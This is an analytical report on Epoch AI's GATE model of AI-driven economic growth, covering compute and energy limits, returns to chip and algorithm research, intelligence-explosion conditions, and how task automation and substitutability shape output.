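Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, and the Earth can lose only so much of it without warming. GATE therefore puts an upper limit on usable computing power:

usable computing power = 1 / (1/Q + 1/limit)

Nearly all of Q is usable when Q is far below the limit, but only half is usable when Q equals the limit, and further chips add less and less. Epoch sets the limit at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, with a range of about 8 × 10^34 to 5 × 10^41. This assumes that computing can use up to 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates in a year, and that chips become as efficient as current chip technology allows in theory.

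The default limit is too high to affect the date of full automation much. Epoch assumes that training an AI that can do everything takes 10^36.5 operations at 2025 software efficiency. At the limit, the world could complete about 60 such training runs a year even if software didn't improve. The stock of chips would take more than 20 years to reach the limit if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year from the equivalent of 15 million H100s.

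Electricity is likely to become a problem much earlier. One per cent of the Earth's radiated energy is about 1.6 million gigawatts, a hundred times current human energy use. AI uses tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI calculates that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers have doubled every year, and that the largest would need 9 gigawatts in 2030 if the trend continued. If AI's total demand also doubled every year from 30 gigawatts, it would match current human energy use in about nine years.

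For the heat limit, Epoch assumes chips around 3,500 times as efficient as an H100, which performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. At the H100's efficiency, 1% of the Earth's radiated energy would support only about 7 × 10^34 operations a year, close to the bottom of Epoch's range.

GATE has no separate stock of power stations or grid connections. A user who expects electricity to hold back AI can represent this only indirectly, by lengthening the two-year timescale or raising the exponent. Either change makes rapid growth more expensive from the first year of the simulation.

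## Research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient

Besides buying chips, investors can fund research that gets more out of each dollar spent on chips and each operation the chips perform. Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of operations per year that a dollar of new chips provides, as in GATE's equation for the chip stock. Software efficiency, S, measures algorithms relative to those of early 2025, so at S = 2 one chip achieves as much as two identical chips did then. Epoch AI counts the returns to these two kinds of research among the settings that most affect the model's results.

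### From spending to efficiency

H and S follow the same equation, which Epoch adapted from Jones's 1995 growth model. For software it is:

growth rate of S = θ × R^λ × S^(−φ) × ceiling factor

R is yearly spending on software research, which starts at $5 billion. The constant θ is set so that growth at the start of 2025 matches Epoch's estimates of 70% a year for software and 27.5% a year for chips.

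The exponent λ determines how strongly progress responds to money. At Epoch's setting of 0.14, doubling the research budget multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.14, or 1.10, so software efficiency grows by 77% a year instead of 70%. Epoch got 0.14 by multiplying two numbers. One is 0.4, the response to extra research effort that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found for a chess program. It is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The other is 0.35, which allows for extra spending driving up the price of research, for example through higher salaries. (A table in the *GATE* paper gives λ as 0.0625 for software, but the paper's text and the current documentation both use 0.14.)

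The exponent φ describes how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easier ideas. The paper sets it at 0.32 for software, so a tenfold gain in efficiency cuts the growth rate to 48% of what it was. A negative φ would mean that earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

The ceiling factor slows progress as efficiency approaches a maximum:

ceiling factor = (log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_start)

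This factor starts at 1 and falls to 0 as software reaches its ceiling. With a ceiling of 10^4, a tenfold gain uses up one of the four available orders of magnitude, so the factor falls to 0.75. If spending doesn't change, software growth after a tenfold gain is 70% × 0.48 × 0.75, or about 25% a year. Getting back to 70% would take about 1,500 times the original budget, or $7.5 trillion a year. On the original budget, the first tenfold gain takes almost six years and the next takes another 17.

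These results depend on which of Epoch's figures one uses. Epoch AI's documentation lists λ as 0.14 and λ/φ as 1.25, which implies that φ is 0.112. In the paper, Epoch calculated φ as 0.32 by using the same ratio with λ at 0.4, its value before the adjustment for prices. The table shows the difference this makes, along with the effect of the higher ceiling in the paper's text.

| Software efficiency | φ = 0.32, ceiling 10^4 | φ = 0.32, ceiling 10^5 | φ = 0.112, ceiling 10^4 |
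|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start of 2025) | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 25% | 27% | 41% |
| 100 | 8% | 10% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 3% | 8% |

The choice of φ matters much more than the choice between the two ceilings. With φ at 0.112, restoring 70% growth after a tenfold gain takes 50 times the original budget, or about $250 billion a year, which a large industry could afford.

A smaller problem is that the starting rate for software is too high. Epoch based the starting rates on efficiency doubling every 2.5 years for chips and every 16 months for software. The equation uses continuous rates, and at 70%, software efficiency doubles in 12 months. The 27.5% rate for chips is correct.

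### How much room is left

Epoch calls the software ceiling "highly speculative" and offers three rough arguments for it. First, one theoretical estimate suggests that training a good image classifier might take only 10^11 operations, while a leading one took 4 × 10^21, which leaves room for ten orders of magnitude of improvement. Second, a comparison with the human brain suggests room for 12. Third, algorithms improved by about four orders of magnitude in the decade after 2014, and Epoch thinks they will more likely than not improve by another four.

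The default ceiling on gains from better algorithms follows the trend, which gives by far the lowest of the three figures. The paper's text gives 10^5, but its table and the current documentation both give 10^4, so this report uses 10^4. The documentation allows any value from 100 to 10^12. At the start of 2025, the largest training run was nearly 11 orders of magnitude short of Epoch's requirement for full automation. With the default ceiling, better algorithms can make up at most four of those orders of magnitude.

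In the model, chips can improve by five orders of magnitude, from 10^18 to 10^23 operations a year per dollar. To get the upper figure, Epoch took the most energy-efficient chips that current technology could in theory produce, spread their cost over ten years and assumed that electricity becomes ten times cheaper. Chip research also gets harder more slowly. With the paper's φ of 0.0769, a tenfold gain lowers hardware growth from 27.5% to 18% a year.

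### Old chips and new chips

H and S enter GATE's equation for effective compute, C, differently, because only better software also improves the chips already installed:

change in C per year = C × (growth rate of S) − δ × C + S × H × I

The first term raises the value of the whole stock when software improves, and the second subtracts depreciation. H appears only in the last term, where it multiplies I, the year's spending on new chips.

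Suppose chips become 10% better and owners only replace the ones that wear out. After a year, about a quarter of the chips are new, so total computing power is up by less than 3%. A 10% software improvement would have raised it by 10% at once. The difference shrinks when the stock of chips grows quickly. If the number of chips grows 2.5-fold in a year, about 70% of them are less than a year old and have the latest design.

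Software research is also much cheaper at the start of the simulation. Doubling it costs $5 billion a year and adds 7 percentage points to the growth of software efficiency. Doubling chip research costs $100 billion and adds less than 3 points to the growth of hardware efficiency. But the $5 billion covers only the salaries of an assumed 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each, not the chips they use to test their ideas.

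### When AI research speeds itself up

In GATE, better algorithms speed up research only by making the economy richer. But if AI systems did the research, better algorithms would also let the same chips run more AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the condition under which this makes progress accelerate.

Assume that AI does all the software research, on a fixed number of chips. The amount of research is then proportional to S. Putting S in place of R in the growth equation, and leaving out the ceiling, gives:

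growth rate of S = constant × S^λ × S^(−φ) = constant × S^(λ − φ)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than φ, because each improvement then adds more research capacity than it takes to find the next one. If λ is smaller, growth slows down even though AI does all the work. Economists usually write the condition for growth to speed up as r > 1, where r = λ/φ is the returns to research. This ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles.

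If λ is 0.4 and φ is 0.32, r is 1.25. Without a ceiling, efficiency growth that starts at 70% a year would rise to 84% after a tenfold gain, and efficiency would become infinite after 18 years. GATE's ceiling would prevent this. With a ceiling of 10^4, growth falls to 63% after the tenfold gain, even though r is above 1. At these values of λ and φ, research accelerates only if the ceiling is above roughly 270,000, which is higher than either ceiling in Epoch's paper.

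Aghion and colleagues reach a similar condition for ideas in general. They divide research into tasks that substitute poorly for each other. If AI takes over some of the tasks and then stops, ideas arrive faster for a while, but the long-run growth rate doesn't change, because researchers on the remaining tasks become the bottleneck. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and growth settles at a higher, steady rate. Full automation changes the result. Machines then replace researchers entirely:

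growth rate of ideas = K × A^(−φ)

A is the stock of ideas and K is capital, which people buy with the output that ideas make possible. If φ is below 1, growth accelerates and output would become infinite in a finite time. Since λ is 1 in this equation, the condition is again that r exceeds 1.

Acceleration doesn't always require full automation. When the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, automating half the tasks in research and half in the rest of the economy can be enough. If good ideas are running out, even full automation may not cause acceleration. AI can search for ideas faster than people can, but Aghion and colleagues note that it would not change which ideas there are to find.

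### Estimates of the returns to research

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers measure the effect of each change. Erdil and colleagues converted its improvements between 2013 and 2024 into equivalent savings in computing time. They measured research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1.

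Epoch AI had only one average rate of progress for each of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming and programs that solve logic problems. It compared each rate with the number of people publishing in the field. The median estimates were all above 1, but none significantly so. Epoch AI put more weight on the chess result because the data were better.

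For the US economy as a whole, Erdil and colleagues estimated an r of only about 0.25, but they were sceptical of this estimate too. Research and productivity rose so closely together from 1948 to 2014 that the 67 years of data were only about as informative as three years would be for estimating λ and φ separately. The data also gave only weak evidence that the measured research affected productivity at all.

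Later estimates for AI are higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites work by Ho and Whitfill, who estimated that r was between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a study by Davidson and Houlden for the research group Forethought, gave a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated a chance of about 60% that progress would accelerate, at least initially, after AI took over AI research.

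| Field | Returns to research, r |
|---|---|
| US economy | 0.25 |
| Chess software | 0.83 |
| Four other kinds of software | Medians above 1 |
| Three subfields of AI | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| AI software, Davidson and Houlden's range | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Software in GATE | 1.25 |
| Chips in GATE | 5.2 |

GATE's software figure oddly combines λ from the chess study, which Epoch used because its data were so good, with r from a range of software fields, most of which had much worse data. Using the chess result for both would raise φ to 0.48 and cut growth after a tenfold gain to 17% a year. The figure for chips comes from Davidson, who divided the growth of computing power per dollar from 2006 to 2022 by the growth of cumulative research spending.

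Davidson and Houlden also expect much more room for improvement than GATE allows. They estimate that after AI can do all AI research, software could become another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient. They think automation would immediately make software progress about 8 times faster, with a range of 2 to 32. So even if r were below 1, progress could be very fast for a while before it slowed.

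### Whether scarce chips would hold AI researchers back

All of these calculations treat research as a single input, but AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas by training and running models. The chess estimate has the same problem, since every test that counted as research also used computing power. If a million AI researchers share the same chips for their experiments, most of them may have to wait.

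*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines researchers and computing power in one equation, with an elasticity of substitution σ between them. It keeps the number of chips fixed and lets AI replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, and progress accelerates when r exceeds 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r must be higher. For example, if researchers and computing power are equally important, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, chips limit research however many AI researchers there are. Progress then accelerates only if each discovery makes the next one easier, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

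A high σ is plausible because more researchers could plan experiments better, discard weak ideas earlier and learn more from small tests. But σ could also plausibly be low, because methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to run expensive tests on large models.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests that computing power and researchers substitute easily for each other, and the estimated σ was 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by how many experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than pay because the models grew so quickly. This measure gave a σ of −0.10.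 A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing power each company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

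Even if σ is below 1, research could speed up a lot before a shortage of chips limits it. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a σ of about 0.7, a figure from American manufacturing that Epoch researchers had used to argue that a software-only acceleration would fizzle out. If researchers and computing power matter equally, unlimited researchers would make software progress about six times as fast as today. This maximum is very sensitive to σ, falling to twice today's speed if σ is 0.5 and rising to 32 times if it is 0.83. Manufacturing data may also be a poor guide to AI research, where a good idea can greatly reduce the computing power an experiment needs.

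Work from 2026 lists the possible bottlenecks more precisely but doesn't show which will matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the computing power used for experiments from that used to run AI researchers and to train new models, and adds human labour for whatever AI can't do. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes the evidence on computing power as mixed. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion.

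Another limit would remain even with plenty of chips. In a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the economist Phil Trammell argues that progress may depend on how well millions of AI researchers can divide up their work and combine the results. The exponent λ is a simple way to represent this. If λ is 0.4, a millionfold increase in researchers makes progress about 250 times as fast. If dividing the work gets harder as the number of researchers grows, λ would fall, and estimates based on human research teams would be too optimistic.

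### What GATE leaves out

GATE has no separate stock of AI researchers, so most of these questions don't arise. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the model, considered this a fatal flaw. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he objected that GATE in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than people. He couldn't see how a more capable AI would do better research in the model, or how AI might speed up the construction of chip factories. GATE also doesn't set aside computing power for research experiments, although Greenblatt believed AI companies were using more for research than for either training or useful work.

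The speed and quality that Greenblatt mentions could affect research in different ways. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a similar distinction between more efficient AI, which does more research with the same chips, and more capable AI, which takes over tasks that only people could do before. GATE includes a version of both for ordinary work, but not for research on chips and algorithms.

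Potlogea and Ho largely accept the point. They say that software efficiency in GATE could technically rise by several orders of magnitude in a year, but only if the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. They therefore call a software intelligence explosion, as people usually imagine it, impossible in the model.

The reason is the low value of λ. For software efficiency to grow a hundredfold in a year, research would have to progress 6.6 times as fast as at the start. With λ at 0.14, that would take about 700,000 times as much money, or roughly 30 times gross world product, even ignoring the ceiling and the growing difficulty of research. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, an AI company could achieve a similar speed-up without the rest of the economy growing.

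A user can raise λ to bring GATE closer to Greenblatt's view. The case for doing so is good once AI does the research, because the factor of 0.35 reflects rising prices for research, and an AI company can run more copies of an AI researcher without bidding up salaries. If AI made research 100 times cheaper, progress would be about 1.9 times as fast with λ at 0.14 and 6.3 times as fast with λ at 0.4. But the higher λ would apply from the first year of the simulation, when people still do most of the research. It also wouldn't account for a shortage of chips for experiments, which could slow research again.

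How much this omission matters for the next few years depends on how much AI research AI already does. Whitfill and Wu assumed AI contributed nothing to AI research before 2025, though they considered 2024 a borderline case. They report a small early result from 2025, in which AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%. At GATE's starting rate, software efficiency improves by that much in about five days.

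In July 2026, Epoch AI reported signs that AI was increasing contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. This is more direct evidence that AI is helping to build AI, but programming is only one of the tasks in AI research. If Aghion and colleagues are right about weak links, even fully automating programming would speed up research only until choosing and running experiments became the bottleneck.

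## How computing power is turned into automated tasks

In GATE, turning effective compute into automated tasks starts with training. For simplicity, the model treats all training as one continuous, growing run. Real developers train many separate models, but computing power grows so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total in both cases.

### From compute to a share of tasks

GATE ranks every task in the economy by how much training an AI needs before it can do it. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on C, the effective compute of the largest training run after an adjustment for inference:

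- Below a threshold, f stays at 10%.
- Between the threshold and the training requirement T, f = 10% + 90% × (log C − log threshold) / (log T − log threshold).
- Above T, f is 100%.

The share of tasks automated, plotted against the logarithm of compute, is flat at first, then rises in a straight line, then stays flat at 100%. Three parameters determine the curve's shape. The starting share is 10%, which Epoch chose mainly to match how much the world spends on computing. The training requirement is 10^36.5 operations. The FLOP gap is the width of the slope in orders of magnitude of compute.

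Epoch sets the FLOP gap as a fraction of the distance between the largest training run at the start of 2025 and the requirement. The largest run was 5 × 10^25 operations, for Google's Gemini Ultra, so the distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude. The default fraction is 55%, which makes the gap 5.9 orders wide and puts the threshold at 10^30.6. (One passage of the *GATE* paper gives 52%, but its table and Epoch AI's current documentation both give 55%.)

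On the slope, each tenfold increase in compute automates another 15% of all tasks. Davidson's best guess implies a steeper slope, since a 10,000-fold increase in compute takes AI from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Davidson had to interpolate between those two points, because nobody has measured how much training the tasks in between require.

### More inference in place of more training

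GATE counts the benefit of extra inference, such as longer reasoning or picking the best of many attempts, as if the AI system had received more training:

C = C_T × ι^(1/m)

C_T is the compute used in the largest training run, and ι is the largest factor by which inference compute can increase and still improve results, 10^5 by default. The slope m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute. When m is 2, five orders of magnitude of inference are worth 2.5 of training, so C is about 316 times C_T.

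Both defaults come from a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. They found, as a rule of thumb, that one or two extra orders of magnitude of inference compute save about one order of magnitude of training compute. They thought inference compute could increase by two to six orders of magnitude, depending on the task. Epoch AI chose four and added a fifth for overtraining, which its *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* describes as training a model on more data than usual for its size. Overtraining lets developers make a model smaller, so that it takes less compute to run, without making it worse. GATE counts extra inference from the overtrained model, where inference takes the least compute.

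Results from newer models that reason at length fit the rule. In MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text) to match the score that better-trained models reached with 111,300 on a test of hard science questions. That is 14 times as many, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, although MIRI gives 1.4. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord estimates that one order of magnitude more inference is worth half to one order of magnitude more training, so Epoch's choice of 2 orders of inference per order of training is at the cautious end.

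The assumption that inference compute can increase by five orders of magnitude is less cautious. Most individual techniques work over only one or two. Exam questions are also a favourable case, because making many attempts helps most when a computer can check which one is right. GATE assumes the same possible increase for every task, including those where a mistake may take months to show up.

### The distance to full automation

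The inference allowance raises the starting position from 10^25.7 to 10^28.2. That leaves 2.4 orders of magnitude before AI starts to automate more than the initial 10% of tasks, and 8.3 before it can do all of them. The largest training run therefore has to reach 10^34 rather than 10^36.5. The table shows how these distances change as each setting varies within Epoch's range.

| Setting | Orders of magnitude to the threshold | Orders of magnitude to full automation |
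|---|---|---|
| Defaults | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| No allowance for inference | 4.9 | 10.8 |
| Inference slope of 1 | Already passed | 5.8 |
| Inference slope of 4 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Training requirement of 10^33 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Training requirement of 10^41 | 4.4 | 12.8 |
| FLOP gap fraction of 40% | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| FLOP gap fraction of 80% | Already passed | 8.3 |

Greenblatt asked in his review whether including inference makes any difference. Including it halves the distance to the threshold, which may be more than Epoch intended. Epoch chose 55% because some studies predict that AI could automate much more within a decade, and on the trend it used, a decade adds five orders of magnitude to the largest training run. But Epoch counted those five orders from the training run alone, while the simulation adds inference, which covers half of them on the first day.

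The planner can cover most of the rest quickly by reallocating existing chips. At the start, the world's AI chips can perform 10^28 operations a year, 200 times the number used in the largest training run. If the planner uses half of that capacity for a year-long training run, that run will be 100 times as large as the previous largest, which covers two of the 2.4 orders of magnitude.

In reality, competing companies own those chips. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss GATE in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), where Benzell raises this problem. Rival companies duplicate much of each other's training, so he would divide GATE's training figures by five, for the five leading developers. That lowers them by 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is a small part of the distance to full automation but almost a third of the distance to the threshold.

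Better algorithms can supply at most four of the 8.3 orders of magnitude needed for full automation, so at least 4.3 must come from more and better chips and from using a larger share of them for training. The largest training run would then take at least 10^30 physical operations. The *GATE* paper cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that the time needed to move data could severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. GATE leaves this limit out, so the last few orders of magnitude may be much harder to cover than the first few.

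### What it takes to run a digital worker

Once AI can do a task, the number of digital workers doing it is the computing power assigned to it divided by what one worker needs:

digital workers = inference compute for the task / runtime cost per worker

Running AI on a task takes at least 10^(15 + 9i) operations a year, where i is the task's rank, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The table applies this formula to the 10^28 operations a year available at the start, as if AI could already do every task and all the chips were used for just one. A dollar of chips provides 10^18 operations a year.

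| Task's place in the ranking | Operations a year per worker | Cost of the chips per worker | Workers supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 10^15 | $0.001 | 10 trillion |
| A quarter of the way up | 1.8 × 10^17 | $0.18 | 56 billion |
| Halfway | 3.2 × 10^19 | $32 | 320 million |
| Three quarters | 5.6 × 10^21 | $5,600 | 1.8 million |
| Hardest | 10^24 | $1 million | 10,000 |

The figure for the easiest task comes from optical character recognition, one of the first tasks computers took over. An early neural network needed about a million operations to recognise a character. At 20 characters a second, that is 6 × 10^14 operations a year, which Epoch rounded up. For the hardest task, Epoch started from Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Epoch raised this to 10^24 because the brain is very efficient.

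The increase of nine orders of magnitude is therefore the difference between the computing power needed to read letters and that needed to run a brain. Epoch puts the uncertainty at two orders of magnitude in either direction, so chips for the hardest task could cost from $10,000 to $100 million per worker. The costs for tasks of intermediate difficulty come from a straight line through the two estimates. Benzell and Fradkin nevertheless thought this part of GATE was the best calculation of its kind they had seen, though they wondered how far it could be extrapolated.

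These are minimum costs, for an AI with enough training to do the task directly. If it relies on extra inference instead, GATE multiplies the cost by

(training compute the task requires / largest training run)^m

At the limit of the inference allowance, the training run is 316 times too small. If m is 2, each worker then needs 100,000 times the minimum computing power to run.

In GATE, AI therefore becomes able to do every task somewhat before it can replace most people in the hardest work. When the largest training run reaches 10^34 operations, AI can do the hardest task, but each AI worker doing it needs 10^29 operations a year. If the world had 10^35 operations a year to spare for that task, it could run a million such workers, compared with 3.6 billion people in the labour force. If the training run and the available computing power both then grew tenfold, each AI worker would need a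 hundredth as many operations, and the world could run a billion of them.

Golub wanted a clearer explanation of why larger models should need less inference, since developers usually charge the most per token for their largest models. The reason is probably that a better-trained model solves a problem more directly, with fewer attempts. The assumption in GATE is stronger, because the minimum compute needed for a task depends on the task and not on the size of the model. Reading a letter therefore takes the same compute even after the training run has grown a hundred-millionfold. That is reasonable if companies use small models for easy work, though in GATE's formal setup they use the largest model for everything.

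Training beyond 10^36.5 achieves nothing in these equations. AI can already do every task, and the runtime costs are at their minimum.

### Where the training requirement comes from

The figure of 10^36.5 operations is a rough central estimate from Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report. According to Cotra, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years. Training Gemini Ultra took 50 times as many, and the model could not do everything a 30-year-old can. Cotra expected machines to learn much less efficiently than people, so most of the report's estimates were far higher than 10^24.

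The writer Scott Alexander explains the method in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Several anchors were estimates of the computation needed to train a system comparable to the brain. These estimates depended on whether the system had to learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years, because learning longer tasks takes more computation. The most extreme anchor was the computation done by all animal brains throughout evolution. Cotra combined the anchors in a weighted average, and their wide spread is why Epoch allows a range from 10^33 to 10^41.

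Alexander thinks the anchors have held up quite well. The version based on tasks lasting seconds now looks too low, since AI can do most such tasks, and the version based on years looks unnecessarily high. Keeping only the version based on a human brain that plans over hours to days barely changes the average. Cotra's predicted dates, centred on the 2050s, now look much too late, but Alexander blames the forecast of growth rather than the anchors. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch later put the figure at 200%.

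This is only weak support for the requirement, because Alexander's main evidence is his subjective impression that it fits how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors from the start and expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander sees no such change so far, but even if he is right, 10^36.5 could be the wrong figure for current methods.

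The units also don't match, because Cotra estimated the computation required with 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures software relative to early 2025. Epoch describes no adjustment for the five years in between. If efficiency doubled every 16 months, the requirement in 2025 terms would be 1.1 orders of magnitude lower. If it tripled every year, in line with the 200% figure, the requirement would be 2.4 orders of magnitude lower, and the distance to full automation would shrink from 8.3 to 5.9 orders of magnitude.

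Even that correction assumes that Cotra's figure describes 2020. In a comment Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that Cotra put machines about 2.5 orders of magnitude behind the brain partly by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts. For example, dialysis machines are less efficient than kidneys, and solar panels are more efficient than leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given about the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so it isn't clear which year's algorithms Cotra's figure refers to.

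Cotra estimated the computing power required for transformative AI, meaning AI with an enormous effect on the world. GATE uses the same number for AI that can do every task, including manual work. AI could transform the economy without being able to do everything, which suggests that GATE's number is too low.

### An assumed curve

Benzell's main complaint about this part of GATE is that Epoch simply assumed the curve from compute to automation. He and Fradkin mistakenly describe it as a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. In both the paper and the documentation, the function is a straight line between two flat sections. Benzell's objection applies equally to this function, which Epoch chose because it is simple. Epoch says the model would work with any other function.

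The shape of the curve greatly affects the predicted date of full automation. An S-shaped curve as steep in the middle as GATE's line would reach 99% of tasks only 3.7 orders of magnitude after the line reaches 100%, and would never quite reach 100%. With the straight line, the last tenth of tasks takes no more additional training than any other tenth. Earlier automation gives little reason to expect this, since the last few tasks in a job are often harder to automate.

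Fradkin also tried lowering the FLOP gap fraction from 55% to 40%. This delayed the first big increase in output by a year, and he found it suspicious that a number nobody knows had so much influence. The delay occurs because the threshold moves from 2.4 to 4.0 orders of magnitude away, as the distance table shows. The distance to full automation stays the same, so this parameter mostly affects what happens before full automation.

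Fradkin accepts that 10^41 operations would be enough to automate everything, but doubts that having the computing power guarantees full automation. Developers might still lack the right algorithm, or need years to work out how to make a model reason well about a particular kind of work. GATE's option for uncertain investors is one way to represent this. If the highest share of tasks that investors think can be automated is 80%, automation in the simulation stops at 80%.

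Epoch concedes that leaving training data out of GATE may make its timelines too optimistic, particularly for tasks that AI can learn only through physical experiments or contact with the real world. Developers can easily copy text from the internet, but they have to wait for the results of a drug trial.

In GATE, a task is either beyond AI or one that AI can do as well as a person, given enough inference. This leaves out tasks that AI does imperfectly. Software writes the transcript for Fradkin's podcast, for example, but he still corrects it now and then. If an AI makes rare but expensive mistakes, somebody has to check its work, and that checking is a task too. Automating the transcript also didn't free a worker, because Fradkin and Benzell probably wouldn't have produced a transcript without the software.

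GATE's list of tasks never changes. Golub suggested that automation would create new tasks, such as taking part in medical trials of drugs that AI has developed, and asked Epoch to discuss how ignoring them affects its conclusions. If people kept inventing work harder than anything on the present list, the training compute needed for full automation would rise. Extending GATE's slope suggests that lengthening the list by 15% with harder tasks would add roughly one order of magnitude. Benzell could imagine new tasks appearing faster than AI learns the old ones, though he didn't think it the most likely outcome. In that case, more computing power would keep automating tasks without ever reaching full automation.

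## How far unautomated tasks hold back output

AI will be able to do many tasks before it can do all of them. How much this partial automation raises output depends on how much the remaining tasks limit production.

GATE adds tasks together with a constant-elasticity formula:

T = (average of T_i^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

T_i is how much work people and digital workers do on task i. T is the economy's total labour input. It replaces L in the production function, so output is proportional to T^0.65. Epoch sets ρ to −0.65 by default, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution σ of about 0.61.

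### The ceiling on output

Suppose AI supplies unlimited labour for a share f of tasks, and everyone else stays in their old job. Because ρ is negative, T_i^ρ shrinks to zero as T_i grows, so the automated tasks drop out of the average and only the other 1 − f remains. T therefore rises by a factor of (1 − f)^(1/ρ), however many digital workers there are. Raising this to the power 0.65 gives the ceiling on output:

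ceiling if workers stay = (1 − f)^(0.65/ρ)

With ρ at −0.65, this is simply 1/(1 − f). If displaced workers can move, each remaining task also gets 1/(1 − f) times as many people:

ceiling if workers move = (1 − f)^(0.65/ρ − 0.65)

With the default ρ, this is (1 − f)^−1.65. The table also includes a ρ of −2.33, which follows from Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, and −5, the bottom of Epoch's range. All figures are multiples of output with no AI labour, with ordinary capital held fixed.

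| Tasks with unlimited AI labour | ρ = −0.65, workers stay | ρ = −0.65, workers move | ρ = −2.33, workers stay | ρ = −2.33, workers move | ρ = −5, workers stay | ρ = −5, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.05 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 10 | 45 | 1.9 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 6 |

GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated and far more digital workers than those easy tasks need, so its starting output already includes the gain from automating them. With mobile workers, the default ceilings on output are 1.5, 2.6 and 38 times that starting level.

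Output gets close to its ceiling well before AI labour is unlimited. If AI can do half of all tasks and workers don't switch tasks, ten times as much labour on the automated tasks raises output 1.6-fold, and a hundred times as much raises it 1.9-fold. The ceiling is 2-fold. Beyond that point, more copies of the same AI add almost nothing, and only an AI that can do new tasks helps much. In GATE, low substitutability between tasks therefore favours using computing power for training over running more digital workers.

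The *GATE* paper understates the bottleneck in one example. It says that with ρ at −0.5, unlimited labour on a third of tasks would multiply total output by 2.25, but that figure is the increase in T, the labour input. Output would rise only about 1.7-fold, because labour has an exponent of 0.65.

### Where displaced workers go

By default, GATE's workers switch immediately to the remaining unautomated tasks and are just as productive there. In the alternative setting, each worker is born with skills for a single task and can never do another. The *GATE* paper says that labour reallocation usually makes only a modest difference to the path of growth.

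Assuming that displaced workers stay in their old tasks is reasonable early on. With 30% of tasks automated, letting them move raises the ceiling on output by 26%, whatever the value of ρ, but with 90% automated it raises the ceiling 4.5-fold. When tasks substitute poorly, mobility accounts for most of the gain. With ρ at −5 and half of tasks automated, output can rise by 9% if workers stay and by 72% if they move. Even if the economy needed every task in fixed proportions, moving the displaced workers would still raise output by up to 57%.

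Andrey Fradkin criticises both settings in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, arguing that gardeners all over the world would neither switch seamlessly to delivering food nor all stop working for good. Epoch concedes that GATE leaves out retraining, job searches and the difficulty of moving to another region. The research Epoch cites on large labour-market shocks typically finds that these obstacles are substantial.

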